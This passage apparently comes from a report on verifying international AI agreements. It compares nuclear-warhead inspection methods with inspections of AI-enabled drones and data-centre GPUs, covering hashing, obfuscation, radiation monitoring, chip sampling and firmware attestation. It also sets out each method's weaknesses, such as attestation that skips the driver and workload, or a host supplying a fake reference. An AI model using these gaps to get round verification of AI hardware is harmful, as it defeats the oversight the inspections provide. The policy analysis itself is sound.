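Mittelsteadt also suggests a cruder inspection that looks only for AI chips in the weapons subsystem. An ordinary processor can run AI too, though often more slowly, and he concedes that such a processor may be enough for a small drone.

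### After the inspectors leave

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that an inspection alone gives only short-lived assurance, so he adds anti-tamper techniques, which make later changes difficult or detectable but do not prevent them.

| Technique | How it would work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it at the next visit, or a device in the drone broadcasts a new hash from time to time | Somebody might break the hash formula, though he considers this extremely unlikely |
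| Obfuscation | Inspectors keep a scrambled copy of the code that still runs but that nobody can read | Attackers could unscramble the best versions of the time in about a day |
| Radiation monitoring | A sensor learns the radio emissions of the approved software and reports unfamiliar patterns | Emissions change as chips age and near power lines or radar jammers |

The hashing device would have to read the drone's memory directly instead of relying on the drone's software. It would also have to hash the libraries and settings, or it would miss a change like the one in Vavrek and colleagues' example.

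Radiation monitoring avoids this by measuring from outside. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by the US military in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but the experiment tested malware detection, and he notes that AI models that alter themselves in use could confuse the sensor.

### From a detector to a GPU

An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502. At the 6502's transistor density, the H100's circuits would cover roughly 317 square metres, more than a tennis court.

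| | Kütt and Glaser's detector | An H100 in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the processor | 4,237 | About 80 billion |
| Public circuit diagram | Yes | No |
| Software to approve | About 4,000 bytes | Firmware, driver, libraries and whatever the operator runs |
| Updates after approval | None needed | Frequent |
| Task | One comparison | Almost any calculation |

Keeping the design simple therefore does not work for a whole GPU, but it could work for a small part of one, such as an open root of trust.

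Random selection carries over better, at least for the silicon. Factories make identical GPUs in large numbers, so inspectors can choose from a big batch, and the operator loses little if they destroy a few. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing a few GPUs with the chip's design, as Aarne and Petrie do for their guarantee processor. MacArthur and colleagues' argument about size may not fully apply to GPUs. A GPU is easy to carry home, but the argument also assumes that the inspector can examine the module completely, which is doubtful for a chip with 80 billion transistors.

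Even a sample that matches the design perfectly may be flawed, because the design itself may be weak. Baker and colleagues find that makers of most high-performance chips appear to neglect important security practices, such as asking leading outside experts to attack the design.

A random sample of GPUs soon goes out of date for checking software, because the GPU in the inspector's laboratory keeps the firmware it had on the day of selection while the operator updates the others. Signed reports from the chips could partly solve this problem. Inspectors would take sample chips apart to check that the circuits that measure and sign firmware match the design, and would then rely on reports from the rest. For each update, they would need to review the new firmware but not take new samples. But on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, at least, the reports do not cover the kernel driver or the workload.

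Mittelsteadt's zones are even harder to apply to a GPU because it has no separate part for training, unlike a drone, which has a separate subsystem that releases weapons.

### Simple instruments and simple machines

Kütt and Glaser kept the measuring device simple and left the complicated, secret warhead unchanged. Mittelsteadt wants to simplify part of the inspected machine itself, which means persuading its owner to redesign it. For AI hardware, simple measuring devices are easier to ask for, because the operator can keep its GPUs and only has to accept a device next to them.

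How simple an instrument can be depends on what it measures. Kütt and Glaser's detector needs about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray, so it can handle at most 20,000 a second. A computer of that kind could probably time a GPU's answers or take thousands of readings a second from a current sensor. But it could not keep up with a network tap that recorded 100 gigabytes per second, which would deliver 5 million bytes in those 50 microseconds. The trusted computer that re-runs samples of declared training is also an information barrier, because it outputs only a pass or a fail, but it needs chips about as powerful as the ones it checks, so a vintage processor could not do the job.

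A simple instrument also needs a genuine reference. If the host supplies a fake for the template, every identical fake will pass. Kimpson's power monitor has the same weakness. Warhead inspectors might need only one good template for each type, since a warhead's design stays the same for years. But many software updates would require data-centre inspectors to take a new reference, giving the operator another chance to contaminate it each time.
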